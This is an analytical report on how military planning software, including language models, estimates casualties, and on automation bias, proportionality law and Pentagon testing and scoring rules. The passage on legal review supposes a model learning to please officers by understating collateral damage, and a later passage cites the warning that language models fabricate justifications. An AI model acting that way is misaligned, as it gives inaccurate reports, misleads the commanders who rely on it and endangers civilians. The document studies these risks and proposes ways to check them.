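A matrix can be worse than choosing at random when more severe outcomes are less probable. Suppose a matrix rates a plan "low" if the probability of a loss is below 50% and the loss is less than half the force, and "medium" if only one of these is true. Suppose also that for every available plan, the probability of a loss and the share of the force lost add up to 75%. A 40% chance of losing 35% of the force is then "low", with an expected loss of 14%, while a 70% chance of losing 5% is "medium", with an expected loss of 3.5%. Every "low" plan has a higher expected loss than every "medium" one, so a commander would do better choosing at random than following the matrix.

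That example is deliberately extreme, but military planners will often face a milder form of it because disasters in war are usually rarer than small losses. More cells would reduce the errors without removing them. A matrix may still help a staff list hazards and agree on which to discuss, and showing the two grades separately keeps some of the information that the colour discards. But software that already has a probability and a number of casualties does not need to convert them into a cell.

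### Ranges, intervals and frequencies

A casualty estimate can give a range of probabilities, such as "a 10% to 30% chance of casualties", or a range of outcomes, such as "between zero and three casualties". The two are easy to mix up.

Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that a range of probabilities adds nothing to a choice between plans that the staff must make immediately. If the commander has no reason to favour either end, a range centred on 20% amounts to 20%. It is useful to the commander to know how far the estimate might move with more information. Suppose two plans both have a 20% chance of casualties. The first figure is based on many similar missions, and a drone flight would barely change it. The second depends on whether a reserve unit is hidden in a nearby wood. The drone has a one-in-three chance of finding the unit, which would raise the estimate to 50%. Otherwise, the estimate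 would fall to 5%. The weighted average is still 20%, but waiting for the drone is worthwhile only for the second plan.

Staffs often label estimates "low confidence" or "high confidence", but "confidence" is ambiguous. In *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (2017), Friedman and Zeckhauser separate three things the word can mean: how reliable the evidence is, how widely reasonable people differ, and how much new information could change the answer. In their experiment, each affected national security professionals' decisions differently. Staffs who label a casualty estimate "20%, low confidence" should therefore specify which meaning they intend.

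A range of likely casualties can leave out the worst case. In the earlier example, 100 soldiers, each with a 1% risk, could move separately, in ten vehicles or in one aircraft. If the software reports the smallest upper limit that has at least a 95% chance of holding, it would display "0 to 3 casualties" for soldiers moving separately, "0 to 10" for the vehicles and "0 to 0" for the aircraft. The aircraft has a 99% chance of no casualties, so the only plan that could kill all 100 people at once would appear to carry no risk. Adding the chance of losing ten or more soldiers, or whatever number would cripple the unit, corrects this.

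Natural frequencies, which express risks as counts of cases, are most useful when a commander has to interpret a warning. Suppose 2% of roads have an ambush, and a sensor detects 80% of ambushes but gives false alarms on 10% of safe roads. In counts, 20 of every 1,000 roads have an ambush, and the sensor flags 16 of them. It also flags 98 of the 980 safe roads. So 16 of the 114 flagged roads, or 14%, have an ambush, although many people given the percentages would conclude that a flagged road is probably dangerous. When Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage gave people problems of this kind in 1995, about 16% reasoned correctly with percentages and 46% with natural frequencies.

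The gain is large, although most people still got the answer wrong. "Five of 100 similar missions had casualties" is also more persuasive than "5%" because it suggests that somebody counted the missions. A language model can write that sentence without any record of 100 missions, so the display should let the user open the list of cases.

### Whether language models use the words as people do

A planning program that includes a language model has to interpret probability words in intelligence reports, such as "an ambush is unlikely", and use them in what it writes for the commander, such as "low chance of casualties".

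Catarina Belem and colleagues (2024) compared how ten language models and a group of people translated uncertainty phrases into numbers. Seven of the models gave numbers similar to people's. But the models' numbers also depended on whether the statement was true, so what a model had learned in training affected the number it assigned to someone else's uncertainty. For example, if an analyst with a good source calls an ambush "unlikely" but the model's training text suggests that ambushes on such roads are common, the model might pass on a higher probability than the analyst intended.

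*An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 matched human interpretations of some probability phrases but not others. The results also changed when the researchers used Chinese instead of English, which matters for alliances that plan in several languages. Both studies used older models, and newer ones may be closer to human usage. But people disagree so much about what these phrases mean that a particular commander could still misunderstand a model that matched the average reader perfectly.

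The text around a label also affects how readers interpret it. Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025) showed people language models' answers and explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. People overestimated the models' accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect each model's internal confidence, people judged more accurately whether the answers were correct. A long, fluent explanation beside "low chance of casualties" could therefore make commanders trust the label more without making it more accurate.

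Developers can avoid part of the problem by taking the word from a fixed table instead of letting the language model choose it. The program can store the probability as a number, look up the matching term and print both. It should also keep the number in every later summary, because a second model that shortens "a 30% chance of at least one casualty among the assault force" to "low risk" would make the estimate ambiguous again.

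A headquarters can find out how its officers interpret "low chance of casualties" by repeating what Kent did in 1951. Before an exercise, each officer writes down, without conferring, the percentage the phrase suggests to them. If the answers range from 2% to 40%, the staff should stop using the phrase.

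## What happens when decision-makers treat an estimate as precise?

A commander who sees an untested "5%" instead of "low chance of casualties" may treat the number as a measurement and stop looking for reasons to doubt it. This is a form of automation bias. The opposite error is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting advice from software even when it is better than one's own judgment.

Experiments have found both errors. In the best direct comparison, military cadets were harder to mislead than civilians. But the cadets could check the software's advice by looking at a picture, and a commander can't check a forecast of deaths that way.

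### Following wrong advice

In 2022 Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries for *Bending the automation bias curve*, published in 2024. Participants saw pictures of aircraft and used the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether each was friendly or hostile. After their first answer, they usually received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could then change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the recommendation was right.

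People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Automation bias was strongest among people who knew a little about AI, and it levelled off among those who knew most. If officers follow the same pattern, a short introductory course on a planning program could make them more likely to accept its mistakes.

In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the original survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Each participant completed ten rounds, with a time limit of ten or seven seconds. The table covers the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against a guide.

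| | General public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 1,592 | 516 |
| Followed wrong advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Estimated chance of following wrong advice when the AI gave it | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Kept their first answer when the advice was right | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did. The 3.9% understates the risk because it is a share of all rounds, including those in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. The 8.3% is more relevant to a commander who has just received a bad estimate.

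Kahn and colleagues think military education and experience with AI may explain the difference. The cadets were also better at the task, identifying 77% of the aircraft correctly in practice rounds. The public identified 52%, barely better than guessing between two answers, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and knowledge of AI, so skill probably isn't the whole explanation, but the experiment can't show that training caused the difference.

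The 516 in the table's last row seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with a cadet who was already right. The 236 cadets played five easier rounds each, and about 44% of rounds came with AI advice, which makes roughly 520 easier rounds with advice, close to the table's figure. Kahn and colleagues count the whole row as algorithm aversion and conclude that aversion was much more common than automation bias, but keeping a correct answer isn't aversion.

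About half the recommendations were right, so cadets received good advice in about 258 rounds and changed their answer in 29 of them. If their first answers were as accurate as during practice, they started out wrong in about 59 of those rounds and accepted the correction about half the time. The same rough calculation for the public gives one time in five. Both groups would then have rejected a lot of good advice, though the cadets less than the public.

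The cadets also responded to how the researchers described the adviser. They changed their answer in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser had supposedly "undergone extensive testing and training", and in 4.6% when the testing was supposedly unfinished. Kahn and colleagues regard this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. It was sensible to trust a tested adviser more, but the researchers had randomised the advice, so both kinds of adviser were wrong equally often. A headquarters could likewise trust a casualty model more because its vendor calls it "validated", if it doesn't ask to see the results.

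### Trust in claimed accuracy

Senior officers also trust an AI more when its stated accuracy is higher. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Each officer rated their trust in an AI technology across nine versions of an imagined war. Nine features varied at random between versions, including the AI's precision, the number of civilians killed and the number of soldiers saved.

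On a scale from zero to one, officers' average trust rose from 0.59 for an AI with moderate precision to 0.70 for one with maximum precision. Civilian casualties had the largest effect, with trust 0.31 lower at the highest level than at the lowest. Officers also trusted the AI less when it was fully autonomous and more when international rules governed it. Lushenko takes these results as evidence against the claim that military personnel defer to machines uncritically.

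The survey measured what officers said about trust, not whether they would follow a particular recommendation. It also gave them the AI's precision and the death toll as facts. In a headquarters, the precision figure may come from the developer, and the death toll may be the software's own forecast. If officers trust an AI more when few civilians die, software that forecasts two deaths when 200 are likely could gain their trust because of its error.

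Users can't easily correct for this by reading the software's text. Steyvers and colleagues, who studied the effect of longer explanations, also found that people were only slightly better than chance at telling a language model's right answers from its wrong ones.

A displayed confidence level helps only if it is calibrated. *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Jingshu Li and colleagues, 2024) tested confidence levels deliberately set too high or too low. People relied too much on the overconfident AI and too little on the underconfident one. When they were given information that helped them notice the miscalibration, they relied less on the overconfident AI, but they also came to distrust AI and ignored some advice they should have used. A warning that "this estimate may be wrong" could have the same drawback, because the commander can't tell from it how wrong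 the estimate is or in which direction.

### Rejecting good advice

People often lose trust in an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found in 2015 that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less willing to use it than people who hadn't, even when they had seen it outperform a human. Casualty forecasts are especially vulnerable to this because good ones will sometimes seem wrong. If a system correctly gives each of 100 missions a 5% chance of casualties, about five will end with casualties, and the commanders of those five may decide that the system is useless.

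A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied. After months of good forecasts, planners may therefore check a planning program least when the enemy changes tactics and its forecasts could become less reliable.

Rejecting correct information can be just as deadly. In 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

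*Bending the automation bias curve* used pictures of aircraft, while *Black Box Warfare* (2026) used a close replica of military targeting software. In *AI for Military Support*, Schneier (2026) reproduces an abstract, apparently from the *Black Box Warfare* study, that reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when collateral damage was high. Features that explained the AI's recommendations reduced the aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluation.

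This is evidence against the fear that people will approve whatever strike the software proposes. But a participant who rejects a strike likely to kill many civilians may be making a moral judgment about the strike rather than showing algorithm aversion, and might reject the same proposal from a colonel. Making people more willing to accept the software's recommendations helps only if those recommendations are good.

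### How a number gains too much weight

Anchoring is the influence of a first number on later judgments. In 1974 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment in which people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number, then estimated the percentage of United Nations members that were African. The median answer was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65, though everyone could see that the wheel was unrelated to the question.

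Experts are susceptible too. In a study published in 1987, Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale had estate agents inspect a house and value it. Agents who saw a listing price of $65,900 valued the house at about $67,800 on average, and those who saw $83,900 valued it at about $75,200. The gap between the average valuations was about 41% of the gap between the listing prices. If officers reacted to the same degree, two programs that forecast 5 and 15 civilian casualties from the same strike would lead them to estimates about four casualties apart.

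Neither experiment had military participants. Kahn and colleagues did not test anchoring, and their design may have reduced it because participants had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice. Officers using a planning program that shows its estimate first would not have that safeguard, so they might follow wrong advice more often than the cadets did. A headquarters could use the same safeguard by having an officer write down an estimate before seeing the software's.

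A precise number can be a stronger anchor than a round one. In 2008 Chris Janiszewski and Dan Uy asked people to estimate a television's true cost from its retail price. Their estimates were further from the retail price when it was $5,000 than when it was $4,988 or $5,012. People may likewise doubt a forecast of 6.75 casualties less than one of "about seven", even though both could come from the same rough population table. The participants in these experiments were also civilians.

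Software could print the base rate for seizing a bridge, 12 of 60 cases, as 20.0%. With only 60 cases, the record is compatible with a true risk anywhere from about 11% to 32%, so the zero after the decimal point adds nothing. Friedman and colleagues observed caution among officials who were given numbers instead of words, but this doesn't settle whether decimals mislead, because a round 20% is also a number.

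People check less when they are short of time. Stephen Rice and David Keller found in 2009 that people depended more on an automated aid when they had less time. The cadets resisted most wrong advice under a ten-second limit, but Kahn and colleagues ran no untimed version, so we can't tell from their results how much the limit mattered. Checking a casualty estimate also takes longer than looking at a wing. An officer who has to approve 100 estimates in an hour has 36 seconds for each, which is not enough to find out whether anyone has watched the building since yesterday.

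*Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), notes in its opening observations that deliberately slowing down, known as "tactical patience", is a recognised way to reduce civilian casualties. One program may also combine several analyses that different people used to do separately, leaving the user to decide only whether to trust the result. An officer in that position could have plenty of time and still not know what to check.

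An experiment with military cadets gives more direct evidence that people shift responsibility to the software. *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (Salatino, Prével, Caspar and Lo Bue, 2025) reports that the cadets played drone operators who weighed an attack on enemies against the risk of collateral damage. In some rounds, an AI gave aggressive or conservative advice. The advice influenced the cadets' decisions in morally difficult cases, and they reported feeling less responsible when working with either AI. The task was simulated, but it is closer to a casualty decision than identifying aircraft is.

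An organisation can also shift responsibility through its rules. Kahn and colleagues warn that if standard procedures instruct staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, bad decisions can follow even if no individual is biased. A sceptical cadet is no safeguard in a headquarters that requires staff to explain overriding the software's figure but not accepting it.

### The proportionality rule

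The weight a commander gives to an estimate of civilian casualties is also a legal matter. The proportionality rule in Article 51 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, prohibits an attack that "may be expected" to cause incidental civilian deaths or injuries, or damage to civilian objects, that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The United States and Israel have not ratified the treaty, but both accept that proportionality binds them.

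The rule covers harm to civilians, so the attacker's own predicted losses do not count toward it. A forecast of civilian deaths alone is incomplete, because injuries and damage to civilian objects also count.

The proportionality rule applies to harm that "may be expected", so whether an attack is lawful under it depends on what the attacker expected or had good reason to expect, not on how many civilians die. A strike can kill many civilians without breaking the rule if the attacker had no good reason to expect them there, while an attacker who expected excessive harm and went ahead can break it even if nobody dies. The count afterwards is evidence about the forecast.

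The legal term "expected" doesn't mean expected value in the statistical sense. A strike certain to kill five civilians and one with a 10% chance of killing 50 both have an expected value of five deaths. The treaty contains no formula that makes the two equivalent, and it sets no number of deaths that is always excessive. Five deaths might be lawful in an attack on a headquarters directing a major offensive and excessive in an attack on one sentry.

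Article 57 also requires attackers to take feasible precautions to avoid or minimise civilian harm, even when the expected harm is not excessive. If a strike by day would cause 33 casualties and the same strike at night would cause seven, a commander can't ignore the night option just because the advantage might justify 33.

### Do numbers displace judgment or inform it?

Jessica Dorsey, a scholar of the law of war, argues in *Proportionality under Pressure* (2025) that numerical tools reduce the proportionality assessment to a computation and push aside the ethical and legal judgment it needs. Her examples include casualty models, risk matrices and the cut-off values that the US military has since dropped. AI systems apply the same approach faster and to more targets. She fears that algorithms will make unlawful decisions seem justified.

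Her argument holds even if the numbers are right. Suppose an estimate of seven casualties is correct and the cut-off is ten. Because seven is below ten, an officer may approve the strike without asking what it would achieve, or whether waiting an hour would avoid those casualties. A more accurate model would not correct this, because the officer has replaced the legal question with the easier one of whether the estimate is below the cut-off.

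The cut-off can also become an anchor. Officers who see "ten" beside every target may come to think of nine deaths as acceptable. The estate agents' behaviour makes this plausible, but none of the experiments described here tested it.

Others reply that estimates can reveal risks that commanders would otherwise miss, and Dorsey acknowledges that these systems can help protect civilians. In *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, Lewis and Ilachinski (2022) of CNA, a research organisation that advises the US military, base their case on several thousand real incidents. They suggest software that detects people entering the target area while the crew concentrates on the target. A second program could compare the images used for a collateral damage estimate with newer ones and flag changes such as extra vehicles near a building. A third would warn a crew following an enemy car that it had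 started following a civilian one.

These programs would address the passers-by and mistaken targets that the standard formula leaves out. Lewis and Ilachinski present them as promising starting points. An analysis of past incidents can't show how crews would respond to the alerts.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a similar check from Palantir. The operator searches the area around the target for schools, hospitals and other civilian buildings. The search always includes a worldwide list of protected sites, and users choose the other sources, the search distance and the number of checks. Retired General David Deptula says he embraces such tools but argues that they would not suit a war with China, in which he expects thousands of targets a day. Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict sees a tension between AI's speed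 and the need to thoroughly assess the people around a target.

The magazine also gives an example of the judgment Dorsey wants to protect. In 2010 Houston Cantwell was flying an F-16 over an Army convoy in Afghanistan when it came under fire from buildings in a town. By his account, the law and his rules of engagement allowed him to bomb them. He and his wingman decided against it because their 500-pound bombs would also have destroyed nearby buildings and the enemy fire seemed to be doing little damage. A gunship with more suitable weapons arrived 15 minutes later and took out the firing positions. An estimate of civilian casualties could have supported his decision, but it would not have shown that the convoy could wait.

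The experiments give each side some support. The cadets followed wrong advice much less often, and *Black Box Warfare* found more aversion, than one would expect if officers simply approved whatever the software proposed, as Dorsey's argument might suggest. But Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias only where participants could see the right answer, and a commander reading a casualty estimate usually can't. The experiments also tested whether people change an answer, while Dorsey's main concern is that they stop asking the right question. Wood and colleagues argue that criticisms of one type of military AI don't always apply to another, and reassuring results may not either.

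The case for warnings depends on people heeding them, and the crew of the Vincennes did not. It also depends on what crews do when the software gives no warning. Kahn and colleagues' experiment could not measure omission errors, in which people miss a danger because the software did not warn them.

Suppose a force carries out 1,000 strikes, and civilians walk into the target area during 100 of them. Unaided crews miss the civilians in half of these cases, or 50 strikes. The table shows how many cases crews would miss with software, assuming the software and the crews make mistakes independently.

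| Cases the software detects | Missed if crews stop looking | Missed if crews keep looking |
|---|---|---|
| 80 of 100 | 20 | 10 |
| 40 of 100 | 60 | 30 |

The better software saves civilians even if the crews become completely complacent, but the worse software helps only if they keep looking and is otherwise worse than having no software. Whether Dorsey or her critics are right about a particular tool therefore depends partly on a detection rate that someone has to measure.

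Salatino and colleagues' results suggest that what a system advises also matters. If conservative advice can discourage an attack as readily as aggressive advice can encourage one, a tool designed to look for overlooked civilians could help protect them. A tool that shows only a casualty total below a limit is more open to Dorsey's objection.

### Relying on an untested estimate

The law judges a commander's decision by the information reasonably available at the time, and does not require the commander to know an estimate's error rate. In its 2003 judgment against the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. An untested estimate is part of that information, and using it reasonably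 includes allowing for its being untested.

The ICRC's position is stricter. It accepts that commanders may use software to help meet their duty to assess information from all available sources, but considers that relying solely on one system's output for a legal assessment is "unlikely to satisfy" that duty. It also says users need a way to judge the system's capabilities and limits in the situation at hand, and enough time to challenge its output. Responsibility stays with the people who plan, decide on and carry out the attack, so the cadets who felt less responsible would have been just as responsible in law.

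Dorsey instead emphasizes the commander's judgment. A measured error rate would not be enough for her, because even a perfect forecast would not settle whether the harm is excessive. A commander could address her concern by treating the estimate as one fact among many, even if it were untested.

The main problem with a strict rule is that human estimates usually have no measured error rate either. If commanders could act only on tested forecasts, they could hardly act on their own staff's opinions. Friedman's survey suggests that quick opinions are often badly overconfident, so a ban on untested software might lead commanders to rely on worse staff estimates that are also untested.

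Still, commanders have good reasons to be more careful with the software than with an intelligence officer. A commander can find out who saw the building and when by asking the officer, but can learn this from software only if it displays its inputs. One program can also repeat the same error in every headquarters that uses it, while different officers will make somewhat different mistakes.

Suppose a program forecasts that a strike will kill five civilians, and the commander judges that the target would justify five deaths but not 15. No one knows that the program's forecasts of five are right only 80% of the time, and that in the other 20% the strike kills 15. The true average is therefore seven deaths. A commander who has no record of past results can't see this from the display. If other intelligence supports the figure of five, approving one such strike may well be reasonable.

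After 100 such strikes, about 20 will have killed 15 people each. By then the force could have found the error by comparing its forecasts with what happened, so its continued reliance on them is much harder to call reasonable. The headquarters that never collected the results is at fault, though the individual commander may still have acted properly on the information available. Official testing rules partly determine who has to do that checking.

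The law doesn't demand precautions that aren't feasible, and what is feasible depends partly on the time available. A commander whose soldiers are under fire may have only the program's estimate and a description over the radio. A commander planning a strike for next week can send a drone, ask a second team for an estimate or wait until the families have left. Accepting an untested figure without taking any of these steps would be hard to defend, especially if a small increase in expected deaths would make the strike unlawful.

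## Who checks these estimates before and after they are used?

The US military has written rules for checking the software behind a casualty estimate. They are mainly for simulators, weapons and programs that classify data, and may not cover a percentage that a language model writes beside a plan. Most of the rules also apply before a tool goes into use, when nobody yet has outcomes to compare with its forecasts.

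### Rules for models and simulations

The Department of Defense's basic rule is Instruction 5000.61, *DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (2024), which requires three checks on any model or simulation that supports a Pentagon decision. Verification establishes whether the program does what its developer described. Validation establishes how accurately it represents the real world for a particular use. Accreditation officially certifies that the program is acceptable for that use.

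Verification of a program that uses Lanchester's square law would confirm that it gives 200 losses when 1,000 soldiers fight 600 equally effective ones. Validation would compare such results with real battles. An official might then accredit the program for comparing two plans, but not for deciding how many hospital beds to send.

The instruction also requires a record of the model's version, data sources, assumptions and limitations, which is much of what a tester would later need. It makes the Defense Intelligence Agency the final authority on how models represent foreign forces, which would include the enemy's assumed effectiveness. Changing that assumption raised the forecast for that battle from 94 losses to 322.

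The instruction does not require a stated probability to match observed frequencies. It treats methods for quantifying uncertainty as a supplement that can inform an accreditation decision, and lets officials scale the whole effort to the importance and risk of the decision.

A rule does not guarantee that anyone validates the models, either. *AI for Military Decision-Making* (Probasco, Toner and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2022 review showing that few tactical or operational models have ever been adequately validated, apart from those based on physics. The review predates the current instruction, but an earlier version had been in force since 2009. Armed forces still use such models, partly because the models help them structure decisions and challenge assumptions.

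A much stricter rule applies to simulations that stand in for live trials when the Pentagon tests new equipment. The Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024) requires testers to quantify the uncertainty in a simulation's results and to decide at the outset how much is acceptable. They must calculate how much data they need, and they may not validate a model with the data used to build it. Their reports must estimate both random and systematic error and state how well the model's results agree with later live tests. A lack of live data can sometimes prevent accreditation.

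This would be a good standard for casualty forecasts, and the manual even allows testers to use data from combat. But the manual doesn't cover planning software, such as a model that predicts how many people will die when 50 vehicles attack a town. A model used in live-fire testing to predict how many people die when a missile hits one of those vehicles does have to meet the standard, because the manual includes crew casualties among the things simulations may explore in those tests.

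### Testing rules for AI

As issued in December 2024, the Department of Defense's manual on operational testing of AI, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation*, excludes generative AI, including language models, until test procedures for it mature. The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a program learns from labelled examples.

A program trained on records of past missions to predict casualties could fall under this manual. Testers would run it on an independent set of cases its developers had never seen. The manual's example measures are accuracy, precision (the share of warnings that were right), recall (the share of real cases the program caught) and robustness against adversarial inputs. None of these would show whether the program's probabilities are calibrated.

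A companion guidebook, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), also leaves generative AI to future editions. It says comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, because their outputs are unpredictable and can depend on small changes in the input. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, notes that technical measures may not correlate directly with performance in the field.

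The guidebook also notes that "model" means something different in machine learning than in "modeling and simulation". An official could therefore argue that Instruction 5000.61 doesn't apply to language models, because they represent text rather than battles. But the instruction defines a model as a "physical, mathematical, or otherwise logical representation" of something, which is broad enough to support the opposite view. If the first reading prevails, a chatbot that writes "5%" could be used without a check that the simulator it replaced had to pass.

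### Legal review and allied rules

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law. The United States is not a party to the protocol but reviews new weapons under its own policy. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, says the main US directive on autonomous weapons, 3000.09, doesn't cover software that analyses intelligence or ranks courses of action. The memo calls for mandatory legal reviews that treat such software as a means or method of warfare.

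Supporters of reviewing this software argue that it has already shaped the decision by the time a human sees its output. For example, a model might learn to give officers the figures they want, understating collateral damage when an accurate estimate would complicate the mission. It is hard to decide which tools to review, since maps and spreadsheets shape decisions too. A government could limit the reviews to software that proposes targets or forecasts deaths. Even then, a lawyer can learn the software's error rate only if someone has measured it.

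Allied rules are more general. NATO's 2021 principles for the responsible use of AI call for AI to have well-defined uses and to be tested within them, but set no standard for stated probabilities. Britain has a directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, and an ethics panel that the Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) describes as a source of expert advice, scrutiny and challenge. The panel could ask whether anyone has tested a forecast, but its advice cannot replace that testing.

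### Fewer testers and faster updates

In May 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered cuts to the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which had issued both 2024 testing manuals. He limited it to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, roughly half its previous staff. In his memorandum, he described some of the office's work as redundant and said the cuts would save more than $300 million a year.

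The pressure for speed then increased. On 9 January 2026 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, issued three coordinated memoranda, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). The memorandum on AI strategy (Department of War, 2026) lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" to eliminate and creates a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. Federal law requires operational testing of major weapons, but much of the detail in the instruction and manuals is the department's own policy, so the board could probably waive it. The memorandum doesn't specify which rules the board should waive.

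The memorandum also calls for the latest commercial models to reach troops within 30 days of their public release. Newer models may well forecast better, so this could improve casualty estimates, but each version needs its own test. Distinguishing a 5% risk from a 10% one takes roughly 150 comparable missions, which a force carrying out ten a month would need 15 months to collect. If the model changes every three months, each version will be replaced after only 30 missions.

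The same memorandum requires measures of AI's effect on missions and feedback from operators within days. Officials could include a score for casualty forecasts among those measures. They could also include one in a new standard framework for assessing AI models. Rosen and Anderson-Samways report that, in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, Congress directed a Pentagon team to develop this framework.

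Checks on forecasts of civilian deaths have lost support too. In August 2022 Lloyd Austin, by then defence secretary, approved the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan. It created a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence and called for standard reporting and data on civilian harm, so that commands could learn from past strikes. Testing collateral damage estimates would require such data. In March 2025 American newspapers reported that the Pentagon was moving to close the centre and a related policy office. Congress had written the centre into law, so officials could cut its staff more easily than abolish it. If the cuts have held, fewer people are collecting data on the outcomes of strikes, although software can now produce many more forecasts to check.

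### CSET's safeguards

A report by Probasco and colleagues for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends five safeguards. Commanders should set the time, place and conditions for using the software, and be ready to stop using it when conditions change. Operators should train and qualify on it, with examinations for those involved in lethal decisions. Leaders should keep recertifying the units that use it. Each unit should have a responsible-AI officer, similar to a safety officer, who should document incidents and harms for a central repository.

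None of the five requires anyone to score a probability. Recertification comes closest, because it includes routinely logging the software's use and effectiveness and sharing performance data with data scientists and operations analysts. Those analysts could score the forecasts if the log contained both forecasts and outcomes. Probasco and colleagues also recommend extra scrutiny for software that makes predictions, unless the predictions rest on well-understood physical laws and directly applicable data. A casualty estimate for an infantry attack wouldn't qualify for that exception.

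Incident reports will probably miss a common kind of error that shows up only when someone adds up the results of many missions. Suppose software gives each of 200 missions a 5% chance of casualties. About ten should end with casualties, but 24 do. No single mission looks like a software failure, because a 5% risk sometimes does lead to casualties, so nobody files a report.

### One estimate, from forecast to score

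A headquarters could find such errors with a simple procedure. Suppose its software estimates a 5% chance of casualties for a plan to seize a bridge. Before the operation, the staff save the forecast in a form nobody can edit afterwards.

| What the staff record | Entry for the bridge |
|---|---|
| Forecast | 5% chance of at least one casualty |
| People covered | The 100 soldiers in the assault |
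| Harms covered | Killed, wounded by the enemy, captured or missing; accidents excluded |
| Period | First 24 hours |
| Assumptions | No more than ten guards, clear weather |
| Source of the number | 10,000 simulator runs, summarised by a language model |
| Versions | Fourth draft of the plan; exact versions of the simulator and language model |
| Selection | Lowest estimate among ten plans |

The last line lets testers measure how far choosing the best-looking plan has biased the estimate. The staff should also save the data the software used, so a later version can forecast the same mission. This would reduce the problem of frequent updates, provided the new version hadn't learned the outcome in training.

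Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to preserve the software's written reasoning as well. That could help an investigator, but Probasco and colleagues warn that language models can fabricate justifications for their recommendations, so the staff would still need the simulator's output to establish where the 5% came from.

A day after the attack, an officer with no stake in the software records the outcome in the categories the forecast used. One soldier has broken an ankle climbing out of a helicopter. The forecast entry excludes accidents, so the officer records "no casualties". If the entry didn't say whether accidents count, the unit could decide afterwards whether to include the ankle, depending on which answer made the forecast look better.

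The officer also notes that 30 guards held the bridge instead of the expected ten. The mission should stay in the record, because if testers dropped every mission whose assumptions proved false, they would never penalise the software for a surprise. They can calculate a second score for missions whose assumptions held, to help tell whether bad intelligence or a bad simulator caused the errors.

Suppose the headquarters eventually has 308 missions from one version of the software. The last column gives the range of true risks compatible with each group's results, at the 95% confidence level.

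| Displayed chance | Missions | Ended with casualties | Observed rate | Compatible true risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 200 | 24 | 12% | about 8% to 17% |
| 20% | 100 | 36 | 36% | about 27% to 46% |
| 50% | 8 | 5 | 63% | about 24% to 91% |

The software clearly underestimates the risk in the first two groups. Its Brier score for those 300 missions is 0.159 (lower is better). Forecasting the 20% base rate for every mission would have scored 0.160, so the forecasts were almost worthless as probabilities, although they separated safer plans from more dangerous ones.

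To recalibrate the software, the staff replace forecasts of 5% with 12% and forecasts of 20% with 36%. The corrected forecasts would score 0.147 on the same missions, but this makes the correction look better than it is, because the new figures came from those missions. The staff should follow the Pentagon's rule for test simulations and check the correction on missions they did not use to produce it.

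Eight missions are too few to correct the estimate for the third group, so the staff should withdraw the "50%". The screen could instead show that five of eight earlier plans with this rating led to casualties. Leaving it blank would be dangerous, because these may be the riskiest plans and a commander could take the blank to mean that a plan is safe.

Probasco and colleagues describe how the US Navy restricts its Close-in Weapons System, a ship's defensive gun that can fire autonomously. Crews enable autonomous firing only under strict conditions and follow a well-known protocol. A headquarters could likewise require a minimum number of scored missions before its software displays any percentage.

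### The step nobody publishes

Scoring estimates against actual casualties is the step with the least public evidence. Forecasts and casualty counts both exist, but public examples of a force comparing the two to score its forecasts are very hard to find. Researchers have scored a Canadian intelligence unit's forecasts, so secrecy doesn't make scoring impossible.

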